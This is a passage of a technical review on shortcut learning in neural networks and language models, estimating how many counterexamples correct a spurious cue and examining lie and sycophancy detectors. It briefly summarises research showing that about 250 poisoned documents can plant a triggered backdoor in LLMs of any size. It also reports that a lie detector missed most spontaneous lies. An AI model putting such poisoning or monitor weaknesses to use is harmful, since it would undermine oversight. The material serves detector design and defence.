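The toy model closely resembles one that Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues used in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) to explain a surprising experimental result. They trained networks of increasing size to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Most of the blond people in CelebA are women, so gender is a shortcut, and blond men make up only about 1% of the images. They gave the smaller groups more weight in the loss so that all four combinations of hair and gender counted equally.

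The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. Wider networks reached zero training error on every group, but their test error on the worst group rose above 60%, even as their average test error fell. The wide networks had apparently memorised the blond men in the training set and still used gender for everyone else. The narrow network couldn't memorise them, so it had to learn a pattern that also worked on new pictures.

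To explain this, Sagawa and colleagues analysed a linear classifier whose inputs were a concept, a shortcut and many noise coordinates that it could use to memorise examples. As in the toy model, they looked for the smallest weights that fit every training example. They proved that if conflict examples are rare enough and there are enough noise coordinates, the classifier gets at least two thirds of the examples in its worst group wrong, which is worse than guessing. Under similar conditions but without the noise coordinates, the worst-group error is below one quarter.

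Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) simulated the same contrast in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*. They made the shortcut match the label in 90% of training examples and scaled it up so that it was easier to learn. Without noise unique to each example, a linear model first learned the shortcut, then moved to the concept to fit the remaining 10%. With that noise, the model memorised the remaining 10% instead and failed on new examples of that kind.

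Sagawa and colleagues found that, unlike in the toy model, the proportion of agreeing examples matters even when training runs to the end. This is because their concept is noisy. A classifier that relies on it gets some agreeing examples wrong and has to memorise them, so adding agreeing examples increases the amount it must memorise. In the toy model the concept is always clear, so using it requires no memorisation.

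A small change to the toy model reproduces the effect. Suppose that the concept is unreadable in a fraction *f* of the *N* agreeing examples, so that their concept coordinate is zero, but clear in all the counterexamples. On each unreadable example the shortcut supplies a margin of α, and the classifier has to memorise the other 1 − α. The threshold becomes

*n* > (*r*²/4)(1/*t*² − 1/*a*²) + *fN*/4.

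If the concept is unreadable in 1% of 10,000 agreeing examples, the threshold rises from 15 to 40. With 100,000 agreeing examples, it rises to 265.

It is usually much easier to tell whether a passage contains code than whether it contains a lie. For a lie detector, collecting more examples where the two agree could therefore make the shortcut harder to remove, and discarding some could help. Sagawa and colleagues randomly removed examples from CelebA until all four groups were the same size, which left only 3.4% of the data. A wide network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best network trained on the full data with extra loss weights. The average error was about the same for both.

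Some evidence suggests that a network may memorize exceptions in a small number of channels. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) studied an image network trained on Waterbirds, a dataset of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. The background matches the bird in about 95% of the training images. They zeroed up to three of the network's channels, choosing those with the largest weights or the largest effect on the loss. This changed training accuracy by up to 11.96 percentage points on the groups where the background conflicts with the bird, but by at most 2.15 on the groups where it matches. Test accuracy on the conflicting groups stayed relatively stable, as one would expect if the channels held details of particular training images.

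The contrast is weaker evidence for memorisation than it seems. Before the channels were removed, the network got only 48% of one conflict group and 70% of the other right in training, compared with more than 97% of the agreeing groups, so it had not memorised many of the exceptions. Removing channels is also more likely to cause errors on images that the network barely gets right, whatever those channels were doing.

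### What changes inside a network

In the toy model, counterexamples leave the concept and shortcut coordinates unchanged and only shift weight from the shortcut to the concept. If real networks work the same way, a network that follows the shortcut should still contain a usable representation of the concept.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a network that relies on a shortcut has often learned the intended concept too. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. On test images with mixed backgrounds, its accuracy on the worst group was 38.4%. Replacing the backgrounds with plain grey raised this to 94%, almost the same as for a network trained on balanced data. The network could recognise the birds, but its predictions often followed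 the background when the two conflicted.

They then tried to correct such networks by retraining as little as possible. They trained a network on the ordinary confounded data, replaced its final layer, and froze the rest. They trained the new layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group, so that the shortcut no longer predicted the label. This amounts to fitting a probe on the network's activations, using data in which half the examples are counterexamples. They applied the method to four standard datasets, including two text datasets with BERT, a language model from 2018. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge how two sentences are related, and the shortcut is that words such as "never" suggest a contradiction. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic group.

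| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy before | Worst-group accuracy after | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Average accuracy fell because it is weighted mostly toward groups where the shortcut agrees with the label, and the shortcut had been helping there. The gain was smaller on MultiNLI than on the image datasets, so reweighting the existing features was not a complete fix.

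A network trained on confounded data doesn't always retain the concept. Kirichenko and colleagues also made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half as the shortcut and a harder picture in the bottom half as the concept. When the two halves matched perfectly in training, the networks relied entirely on the top digit and got 0% of the worst group right. A new final layer could still recover the concept when the harder picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but not accurately when it was a photograph of a car or truck. When 1% of the training images were counterexamples, a new final layer could recover the concept from the photographs too. Here the counterexamples seem to have helped the network build the feature, not just give it more weight.

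These networks were trained from scratch, whereas the Waterbirds network had already been trained on a large collection of photographs. A pretrained language model is more like the Waterbirds network, since it can represent language, tone and the presence of code before fine-tuning begins. If the model represents a concept poorly, such as a subtle kind of deception, a new final layer may have few useful features to use.

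Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested whether more elaborate training methods produce better features. One such method, group DRO, repeatedly shifts training towards whichever group has the highest loss. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 90.6%, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training. After the researchers retrained the final layer of both networks on balanced data, accuracy was 90% for group DRO and 91.1% for ordinary training. Across six datasets, including MultiNLI and CivilComments, none of the elaborate methods kept an advantage of more than one or two points after this retraining. Their benefit had come mostly from how the final layer weighted the features.

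Hill and colleagues found, however, that retraining the final layer improved worst-group accuracy only when the new layer's data were better balanced than the data used for the first round of training. They varied the balance of both datasets and found no significant gain when the imbalance was the same. The gain therefore comes from the counterexamples, but because the total amount of data in each round was fixed, the experiment can't show whether their number or their proportion matters. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, also tried the method on medical data and concluded that a retrained network can remain susceptible to the shortcut even when its worst-group accuracy improves.

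### Are the two features entangled?

In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) examines whether the harm from a shortcut depends on how a model represents the shortcut relative to the intended feature. Singh fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, on data with one of three shortcuts. Two were artificial, added to short film-review sentences that the models had to classify as positive or negative. In one version, negative sentences were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In the other, positive sentences began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". The third occurs naturally in MultiNLI, where a sentence that shares many words with another often follows from it.

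At each layer, Singh trained one probe to detect the label and another to detect the shortcut, then calculated the absolute cosine of the angle between their directions. A score of 0 means the directions are perpendicular, and 1 means they lie along the same line. Singh calls a high score entanglement and argues that a shortcut does damage when its direction aligns with the one the model uses for the task.

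Capitalisation reduced accuracy the most. After training without this cue, Llama scored 93.2% on ordinary sentences and Gemma scored 91.8%. When 99% of the training sentences carried the cue, their scores fell to 49.0% and 60.2%. The remaining 1% lacked the cue rather than contradicting it, so they were not strictly counterexamples. In a separate comparison, probably with five times as many training sentences at the same rate, Llama scored 69.6%, but Gemma barely improved, to 61.2%.

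Singh then added a penalty to the training loss that discouraged alignment between the two directions.

| Shortcut and model | Accuracy without the shortcut's help, ordinary training | The same, with the penalty | Gap to shortcut-aligned data, ordinary training | The same, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation, Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% | 30.2 points | 20.3 points |
| Capitalisation, Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% | 37.4 points | 27.3 points |
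| Word overlap, Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% | 15.0 points | 4.8 points |
| Word overlap, Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% | 13.0 points | 2.6 points |
| Speaker prefix, Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% | 14.0 points | 14.2 points |
| Speaker prefix, Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% | 11.5 points | 11.6 points |

When capitalisation was the shortcut, the penalty reduced the final entanglement score from 0.28 to 0.07 for Llama and from 0.23 to 0.05 for Gemma. When the speaker prefix was the shortcut, the score was already below 0.01, and the penalty made no useful difference. Probes still detected the prefix almost perfectly, so Singh concludes that a shortcut can be easy to decode without being harmful, as long as its direction stays separate from the concept's.

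The first half of this conclusion is plausible, and it parallels Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that a network can represent a concept without using it. But the speaker prefix, despite its low entanglement, produced a gap of 14.0 points for Llama and 11.5 for Gemma, nearly as large as the gaps from word overlap. The classifier in the toy model also follows the shortcut, because the shortcut is larger, even though it is exactly perpendicular to the concept. A low entanglement score may indicate that this penalty won't help, but a developer may still need counterexamples.

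The size of the improvements also needs replication. All four large gains are exactly 10.0 points, which would be a strange coincidence across two models and two tasks. The main results come from a single random seed. Singh reports similar trends with three other seeds, but describes them as "illustrative" in the plots.

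## How many counterexamples are needed, and does the number or the proportion matter?

Someone has to find or write each counterexample, so the number needed determines how much work the method takes. If 100 are enough for a training set of any size, one person can write them in a few days. If counterexamples must make up 1% of the training set, a set of 10,000 examples still needs only 100, but a set of a million needs 10,000.

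In the toy model, the threshold is a fixed number of counterexamples as long as the concept is always readable. The first experiments to measure the required amount in pretrained language models, in 2020 and 2021, reported it as a percentage.

### Measuring extractability in bits

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tried to predict how much evidence against a shortcut a model needs before it uses the intended concept instead. They expected this amount to depend on how extractable the concept is compared with the shortcut. They measured extractability by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits it takes to send a feature's labels to someone who already has the texts.

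The sender splits the labelled examples into blocks, each about twice as long as the one before. Labels in the first block cost one bit each, because neither side has a classifier yet. Both sides then train the same classifier on that block and use its predictions to compress the labels in the next one. A label costs −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the classifier gave it. After each block they retrain on everything sent so far. If the first block has *n*₁ labels, then

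MDL = *n*₁ + the sum of −log₂ *p* over all later labels.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels, and a classifier trained on the first block of 100 gives every later label a probability of 0.99. The total description length is 100 + 900 × 0.0145, or about 113 bits. If the classifier never learns the feature and always assigns a probability of 0.5, the total is 1,000 bits. A low MDL therefore means that a model learns to detect the feature quickly and accurately.

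Lovering and colleagues measured MDL while letting the whole network change, whereas a probe leaves the model fixed. Their measure should therefore be closer to the fine-tuning strengths in the ranking of 37 features than to the probe strengths.

### Easy and hard concepts in number sequences

For their first task, they trained a small network from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was the presence of the number 2, and the concept was one of four other properties. They started with 200,000 sequences, half with both features and half with neither. They then replaced between 0.1% and 50% of the sequences with counterexamples, which contained a 2 but lacked the concept and so had a negative label.

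| Intended concept | MDL of the concept, in thousands of bits | MDL of the shortcut divided by MDL of the concept |
|---|---|---|
| A 1 occurs somewhere | 0.29 | 1.259 |
| The sequence begins with a repeated number | 175.74 | 0.002 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 242.20 | 0.001 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 397.64 | 0.001 |

In one test, the intended concept was the presence of a 1 and the shortcut was the presence of a 2, which is about as easy to detect. For that concept, 200 counterexamples, or 0.1% of the data, brought the error to zero. When the concept was that the first and last numbers are equal, the network failed to learn the rule even when counterexamples made up a large share of its training data.

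MDL clearly separates the easy concept from the other three, but the ratios among those three are a poor guide to how much harder one is than another. Sending 200,000 yes-or-no labels with no compression takes 200,000 bits, but the last concept took almost 400,000. Lovering and colleagues attribute this to overfitting in the early blocks, where a classifier trained on few examples is often confidently wrong. A label to which it gave a probability of 0.01 takes 6.6 bits to send.

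### Twenty pairs of features in English

Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned four pretrained language models from 2018 and 2019 (T5, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2) to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. For comparison, they trained an older kind of network that used GloVe, a fixed set of word vectors.

One of the rules concerned the word "ever", which needs a negation in the right place, as in "No student who was wrong ever resigned". The shortcut was the presence of a negation word anywhere in the sentence. The counterexample "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" contains a negation word but is ungrammatical because the word is in the wrong place. Other rules covered subject-verb agreement and missing objects, and other shortcuts included sentence length, tense and particular words. Combining the rules and shortcuts gave 20 concept-shortcut pairs.

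Each training set began with 2,000 sentences, and the share of shortcut-only counterexamples again ranged from zero to 50%. For every pair, the researchers recorded the lowest share at which the model scored above 0.99 on a test that included counterexamples. They calculated the rank correlation between that share and each of three measures of extractability.

| Model | Shortcut's MDL divided by concept's | Shortcut's MDL alone | Concept's MDL alone |
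|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| GloVe network | −0.58 | −0.49 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.08 |

The negative correlations in the first column mean that models needed fewer counterexamples when the concept was easy to extract relative to the shortcut. When the concept was easier to extract than the shortcut, models learned it without any counterexamples. The concept's own MDL was a poor predictor of the number needed, and the shortcut matters at least as much as the concept. For example, a developer who checks only whether a model can detect lies learns little about how many counterexamples a lie detector will need.

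With only 20 pairs, these correlations are imprecise. A value of −0.50 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.8. The GloVe network's result is harder to interpret because it could learn only 11 of the 20 concepts even without a competing shortcut. T5 needed more counterexamples than the other pretrained models, but Lovering and colleagues suspect that this was because they gave it a classification layer instead of having it answer in text, as it had in pretraining. They also point out that they haven't shown extractability to be the cause, which would require changing how extractable a feature is and seeing whether the number of counterexamples needed changes.

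### More pretraining lowers the dose

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) kept the features the same and varied the amount of pretraining text. They pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa from scratch on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion.

Their test set, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS), pairs four grammatical features with five surface features to make 20 ambiguous tasks. The grammatical feature is the intended concept in every task. One grammatical feature is whether the main verb ends in "-ing", as in "Cats who eat mice are purring" but not "Cats who are eating mice purr". The surface features are sentence length, title case, whether the sentence contains "the", whether it begins with "the", and whether "the" comes before "a".

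For each task, they fine-tuned the models on about 10,000 sentences in which the two features always agreed. They then repeated the training after replacing 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the sentences with counterexamples. Following Liu and colleagues, they called this inoculation. Some counterexamples had only the shortcut feature and others had only the intended one, whereas Lovering and colleagues used only the shortcut-only kind.

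The score was the correlation between a model's answers and the grammatical labels on new conflict sentences. It is 1 if the model always follows grammar and −1 if it always follows the surface feature. On a balanced test with equal error rates for both labels, the score is twice the accuracy minus one, so 75% accuracy gives 0.5. The test sentences came from different templates, so a model couldn't do well by recognising familiar sentence patterns.

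| Words read in pretraining | Number of counterexamples at which most classifiers switched to grammar |
|---|---|
| 1 million | No complete switch, even with 100 |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | Already partly switched with none |

Warstadt and colleagues call the change a phase transition because it was so abrupt, but the change inside the models may not have been abrupt. The score depends only on which label a model assigns the higher probability, so it can jump from −1 to 1 while the log-odds move gradually through zero.

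When the models with little pretraining failed, they mostly still represented the grammatical features. In control experiments, each model had to learn one feature at a time, with no competing feature. Nearly all passed, though the models pretrained on the least text had some trouble with two grammatical features, and the researchers excluded runs that failed. Models learned to represent grammar from relatively little text but needed far more before they relied on it over a surface cue.

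The number of counterexamples needed still varied between tasks. When the shortcut was title case and the intended feature was the presence of an irregular past-tense verb, the public RoBERTa needed 10 counterexamples, the models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100, and the smallest model never learned the grammatical rule. Sentence length was such a weak shortcut that most models did not rely on it even without counterexamples.

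More pretraining can make the shortcut easier to use as well as the concept, so it may not reduce the number of counterexamples needed. Developers now fine-tune models pretrained on far more than 30 billion words, and these models may need almost no counterexamples for simple grammatical features. But Qwen3-1.7B, a 2025 model, still favored language over code.

### Why the older studies can't settle the question

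Both studies varied the number of counterexamples while keeping the training set roughly the same size, so doubling the number also doubled the proportion.

| Share of the training data | Number sequences | MSGS | English pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.3% | – | 30 | – |
| 1% | 2,000 | 100 | 20 |
| 10% | 20,000 | – | 200 |
| 50% | 100,000 | – | 1,000 |

In MSGS, RoBERTa switches to grammar when 0.1% of the training examples are counterexamples. This result is equally consistent with ten counterexamples being enough and with one in a thousand being enough. Comparing the columns doesn't settle the question either, because the tasks and models differ.

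In an earlier version of the number-sequence experiment, *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020), Jha, Lovering and Pavlick added between 10 and 100,000 counterexamples of each kind to 200,000 agreeing examples. When the concept was the presence of a 1, the network learned it with only ten shortcut-only counterexamples against 100,000 sequences that had both features. This was a twentieth of the smallest dose in the later study, although the result averages over runs that also contained varying numbers of concept-only examples. Jha and colleagues acknowledged that, because they used only one set of 200,000, they couldn't tell whether a "low" dose meant 2,000 counterexamples or 1% of the data.

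They also found that adding a small number of counterexamples can change a model's errors without teaching it the concept. With up to about 2,000 concept-only counterexamples, the network seemed to swap one shortcut rule for another. It had been treating the absence of a 2 as a sign of a negative label, and it began treating it as a sign of a positive one. Accuracy rose on concept-only sequences but stayed flat or fell on sequences with neither feature. Accuracy rose for all four combinations of concept and shortcut only when more counterexamples were added. A developer who tests only the kind of example they added could therefore mistake the new shortcut for success.

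The original inoculation experiments are even harder to express as a proportion. Liu and colleagues found that 100 examples closed more than 90% of the performance gap for one model on two test sets that exploit shortcuts. One of these sets adds an irrelevant clause such as "and false is not true" to the end of every sentence, because models take negation words as a sign of contradiction. One hundred examples is less than 0.03% of MultiNLI, the original training set, but the model saw them in a separate stage after the main training, where they made up all of the data.

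A small number of counterexamples can also work for the wrong reason. On a third test set, meant to require arithmetic, 100 examples closed the whole gap for one model and 750 did so for another, but both models got substantially worse on the original data. About a third of those examples contained the phrase "more than" or "less than", and 95% of these had the same label. The models had probably learned a few rules of this kind instead of arithmetic.

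### Experiments that separate number from proportion

To tell whether the number or the proportion of counterexamples matters, an experimenter has to vary the number of agreeing examples as well as the number of counterexamples. For instance, one could train on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 agreeing examples and find how many counterexamples the model needs in each case to learn the intended concept. The three thresholds will be equal if the number matters, and each will be ten times the previous one if the proportion matters.

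The number and the proportion could also both matter. Suppose the threshold grows as *N*^β, where *N* is the number of agreeing examples. If β is 0, only the number of counterexamples matters, and if β is 1, only the proportion does. If ten times as much agreeing data raises the threshold from 100 to 200, β is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3. In the toy model, β is about 0.06 when the concept is always readable, but about 0.8 when it is unreadable in 1% of a large set of agreeing examples.

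Training length also affects comparisons between number and proportion. With a fixed number of passes through the data, the model trains on each counterexample the same number of times regardless of dataset size, but a larger dataset means more training steps. With a fixed number of steps, the model trains on each counterexample fewer times as the dataset grows, so the number of counterexamples might appear to matter less than it does. Stopping training early also tests something different from training until the loss stops falling, because proportion has the most influence at the start.

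In a 2026 study that ranked 37 text features, the researcher tested whether the number or the proportion of counterexamples matters. Two features were perfectly correlated in the training data. The researcher added counterexamples that had only the first feature and others that had only the second, all labelled by the weaker feature. The result depended on the number of counterexamples rather than their proportion, for both fine-tuning and probes.

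The fine-tuning result is what one would expect if the models could detect the concept and trained for long enough, but the probe result is more surprising. If a probe followed the line between two class averages, only the proportion of counterexamples in each class would matter. With activation differences at right angles, the probe would switch to the concept under the same condition as the toy model after its first training step. For lengths of 2 for the concept and 3 for the shortcut, the counterexample rate would have to exceed 28%, however many counterexamples that took. The actual probes were regularised logistic regressions, which give more weight to examples they get wrong, so a few counterexamples can affect them more than they would affect an average. Adding data may also have weakened the regularisation, depending on how the software scales the penalty. In either case, class averages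 may predict what a probe learns from a perfect confound without predicting how many counterexamples will correct it.

A larger body of evidence comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker slips examples into the training data so that a model misbehaves when it sees a particular trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining data were enough at every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In fine-tuning experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the number of poisoned examples was again the main factor in whether the attack succeeded, even as the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

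A small, constant number of poisoned examples can teach a language model a rule even when they are a tiny share of its data. But the rest of the data counteracts poisoned examples less than it counteracts counterexamples. The trigger appears nowhere in the clean text, so none of that text teaches the model to ignore it. In a confounded dataset, every example where the shortcut and the intended concept agree reinforces the shortcut that the counterexamples are meant to weaken.

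The fine-tuning experiment is also an imperfect parallel because it varied the amount of unrelated data but kept the poisoned examples and their closest competitors at one to one. Those competitors were harmful requests without the trigger, which the model should refuse. The additional clean data consisted of ordinary, harmless requests. For counterexample training, this suggests that mixing in unrelated data is unlikely to raise the number of counterexamples needed by much, but it doesn't show what happens when there are many more examples in which the concept and the shortcut agree.

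### When the proportion matters

Throwing away examples where the shortcut agrees with the intended concept often helps, as Sagawa and colleagues found with photographs of blond celebrities, so the number of counterexamples can't be all that matters. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) explains this by looking at the most extreme examples in each group. It studies the linear classifier with the largest margin, whose boundary lies midway between the closest points of the two classes.

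The simplest case has one dimension and two classes of unequal size. The more examples a class has, the further its most extreme example is likely to lie towards the other class, which pushes the boundary towards the smaller class. If the data follow a bell curve, the largest of 100 values is typically about 2.3 standard deviations from the average, the largest of 10,000 about 3.7, and the largest of a million about 4.8. With 100 examples in the small class and 10,000 in the large one, the boundary moves by half the difference between 2.3 and 3.7, or 0.7 standard deviations. With a million in the large class, it moves by 1.2.

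A similar calculation applies when the classes are balanced but the groups within them are not, but the boundary tilts instead of shifting. In both cases, discarding data until the sizes match restores the symmetry. If the values are spread evenly over a fixed range, however, the extremes hardly change with sample size, so discarding data makes no difference. Chaudhuri and colleagues found support for their theory on Waterbirds and CelebA.

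In this account, proportion has only a weak effect when the data follow a bell curve. A hundredfold increase in the larger class moved the boundary by another half a standard deviation, much less than a rule like "1% of the data" implies. The effect might be too small to notice in an experiment that varies the amount of agreeing data by only a few times.

The proportion matters more directly when a model can't tell counterexamples from agreeing examples. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) gives an example from experiments on Tülu 3, an assistant with public training data. The model often added "I hope it is correct" to its answers to two-part maths questions, because many such answers in its training data contained the phrase. The researchers varied both the number of answers with the phrase and the number with it removed. The balance between the two affected how often the trained model used the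 phrase.

The loss explains why. If a share *q* of the answers contain the phrase and nothing in the questions indicates which, the average loss for a model that uses it with probability *p* is

−*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*),

which is lowest at *p* = *q*. With 300 answers that contain the phrase and 700 that don't, the model should learn to use it 30% of the time. Another 700 answers without it would lower this to about 18%. No number of counterexamples brings the rate to zero while the original answers remain in the data.

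A classifier that can detect the intended concept, such as code, can tell Spanish code from Spanish prose, so the code rule fits both and the loss can approach zero whatever their proportions. But if a model can't tell lies from truths, and its training data contains 5,000 emotional lies and 50 emotional truths, its best guess for any emotional passage is "lying", with a probability of 99%. It could memorise the 50 truths, but otherwise its answer would change only once the truths outnumbered the lies.

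Most real concepts probably fall between these extremes, since a model can detect them in some passages and not in others. This may partly explain why models struggled with Lovering and colleagues' hardest concepts even when a large share of the examples were counterexamples. The 2026 finding is therefore least secure for weak features such as lying and sycophancy, where developers would most like to rely on it.

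The proportion of counterexamples can also be too high. If a dataset contains only agreeing examples and counterexamples, and *p* is the proportion of counterexamples, the shortcut matches the label in 1 − *p* of cases. At 50% counterexamples, the shortcut carries no information about the label. Above 50%, it predicts the opposite label, so a model can learn the shortcut in reverse. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports results that could reflect this for two models that answer questions about images. As the share of fine-tuning examples with misleading cues rose from zero to 100%, accuracy improved on new kinds of misleading cue but fell on ordinary images.

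### Choosing a dose

Published thresholds are a poor guide to how many counterexamples a new task will need. The smallest dose was two counterexamples in one experiment, ten in another and 200 in a third, and for some concepts 100,000 were too few. Developers can predict which concepts will need more counterexamples than others. A concept that is nearly as extractable as the shortcut should need few, and one that is far less extractable should need many or may not be learnable this way.

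Developers have to find the number of counterexamples they need by testing on their own data. A team could train with 10, 30, 100 and 300 counterexamples, with each set containing the smaller ones, as Liu and colleagues did when they varied the size of theirs. If the sets aren't nested, a difference between two sizes might only reflect which examples happened to be in each set. As in the toy model, log-odds on unseen conflict examples show progress sooner than accuracy does. Near the threshold, it is worth training with several random seeds.

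Repeating one of these runs with a tenth of the agreeing data would show whether proportion matters for this concept. If the result is the same, the team can add agreeing examples later without writing more counterexamples. If the smaller set works much better, discarding agreeing data may take less work than writing new counterexamples, though it can reduce accuracy on ordinary cases.

The trial also needs separate counterexamples for testing. If a model makes no errors on 100 unseen counterexamples, its true error rate on such examples could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. With 20 test examples, it could be as high as 14%. A team that can collect only 120 counterexamples might therefore do better to train on 60 and test on 60 than to train on 100 and test on 20, because it could better check whether the training counterexamples were enough.

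## Does the correction reach cases that no counterexample covered?

Suppose the team with Spanish code and English prose adds Spanish letters and news reports to its training set, all labelled "prose". These counterexamples come from only one of the two conflict cells. The training set now has three of the four kinds of passage, but still no English code. Here is how three possible rules would classify all four:

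| Passage | "Code" rule | "Code and Spanish" rule | "Code or Spanish" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish code | code | code | code |
| English prose | prose | prose | prose |
| Spanish prose | prose | prose | code |
| English code | code | prose | code |

The Spanish prose rules out sorting by language alone and sorting by "code or Spanish". But "code" and "code and Spanish" give the same answers on everything in the training set. If the team had added only English code instead, it would have ruled out "code and Spanish" but not "code or Spanish".

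A lie detector trained on emotional lies and calm truths can make opposite errors, depending on which counterexamples the developer adds. If the developer adds only emotional truths, the detector may still miss calm lies. If the developer adds only calm lies, it may still flag emotional truths.

### When three cells determine the fourth

If each feature adds a fixed amount to a model's log-odds, the scores in three cells determine the score in the fourth. With positive scores meaning "code",

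score(English code) = score(Spanish code) + score(English prose) − score(Spanish prose).

A model that scores Spanish code at +5, English prose at −5 and Spanish prose at −5 gives English code 5 − 5 + 5 = +5, which is correct. Scores of +2, −8 and −2 also get every training passage right, but they give English code 2 − 8 + 2 = −4, which is wrong. In that second model, Spanish adds 6 nats and code adds only 4, so code that isn't in Spanish doesn't get the label "code".

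Further training should help such a model, because the loss is largest where the margins are smallest. In the toy model, which also only adds its features, counterexamples from one conflict cell eventually work as well as the same number split between both. But a neural network can do more than add features, so it can learn a response to code in Spanish that it doesn't give to code in English.

### Adding a whole conflict cell

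The 2026 study of 37 text features tested this on all 663 pairs. The researcher trained the model on both agreeing cells and one entire conflict cell, labelled by the weaker feature, and held out the other conflict cell. Nearly every pair moved 10 to 20 nats towards the weaker feature, about three to five times the average shift from making that feature more intense. The model recovered the held-out cell in 69% of cases.

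The correction failed systematically when the shortcut was more than about 12.7 nats stronger than the intended feature (odds of about 330,000 to 1). The size of the shift may explain much of this. If the third cell moves a model by 15 nats, a model that starts 8 nats on the wrong side ends up 7 nats on the right side, but one that starts 22 nats on the wrong side is still 7 nats short of crossing over.

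The third cell barely shifted the model when the shortcut changed the whole text, as leetspeak does, possibly because a small model has trouble reading leetspeak. If it can't tell a leetspeak lie from a leetspeak truth, it can fit the new labels only by memorising them, and it learns nothing about lies in normal spelling. A developer could check this by training the model to detect lies using only leetspeak examples.

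Most of the failures involved safety-related behaviours such as lying. These features are so weak that a difference in tone or format can easily exceed the limit, though perhaps less often in a larger model.

For these behaviours, the missing cell is also likely to be the one that matters most. For example, the sycophancy detector's positive examples all involve users who want validation. Its developer can easily write honest replies to such users, but it is hard to find cases where the assistant gives in to a brisk, neutral user. Without those cases, "sycophantic, and the user wants validation" fits all the data. A detector that learned this rule would pass every test on the three available cells and miss the rare cases the developer was worried about.

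*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a lie detector with a similar weakness. Its AUROC was 0.94 on responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 on responses from a 70-billion-parameter one, but most of the deceptive responses followed an added instruction to deceive. When the models lied without that instruction, the detector flagged only 9% of the smaller model's lies (about 24 of 271) and 2% of the larger model's (about 2 of 122). The detector may have learned to detect traces of the instruction, though spontaneous lies could also be subtler than instructed ones.

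### Errors on concept-only examples

Lovering and colleagues added only counterexamples that had the shortcut without the concept, because they assumed that real datasets contain such examples but rarely the reverse. In their number-sequence task, where the shortcut was the presence of a 2, they also measured errors on sequences that had the concept but no 2. The training data contained no such sequences. When the concept was the presence of a 1, the error on these sequences quickly fell to zero, as did the error on sequences with only the shortcut, so the correction did reach cases that no counterexample covered.

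With the harder concepts, however, the networks eventually labelled sequences with both features accurately, but not sequences with the concept alone. They behaved as if a positive label required a 2.

In their experiments with English, Lovering and colleagues did not test models on concept-only sentences, meaning grammatical sentences without the shortcut, because these are often hard to generate. A model that had learned "grammatical and contains a negation word" would therefore have passed their tests. Their thresholds for English show how many counterexamples it took to stop models from accepting ungrammatical sentences that had the shortcut. The models may have needed more counterexamples, or a different kind, to accept grammatical sentences without it.

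### Rules and resemblance

Psychologists distinguish two ways of classifying something new. A rule-based learner finds the smallest set of features that explains the labels. An exemplar-based learner compares the new item with known examples on all their features. English code shares one feature with Spanish code and another with English prose, so for an exemplar-based learner the two comparisons cancel out. Adding Spanish prose to the training set doesn't help, because it shares neither feature with English code.

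Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) used this distinction to test neural networks in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*. They trained a small recurrent network to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with the word "film" as the shortcut. When the training data contained only the two cells where the shortcut agreed with the sentiment, the network correctly classified 19.7% of the reviews in one conflict cell. Adding the other conflict cell to the training data raised accuracy on the first to 30.1%, still well below chance.

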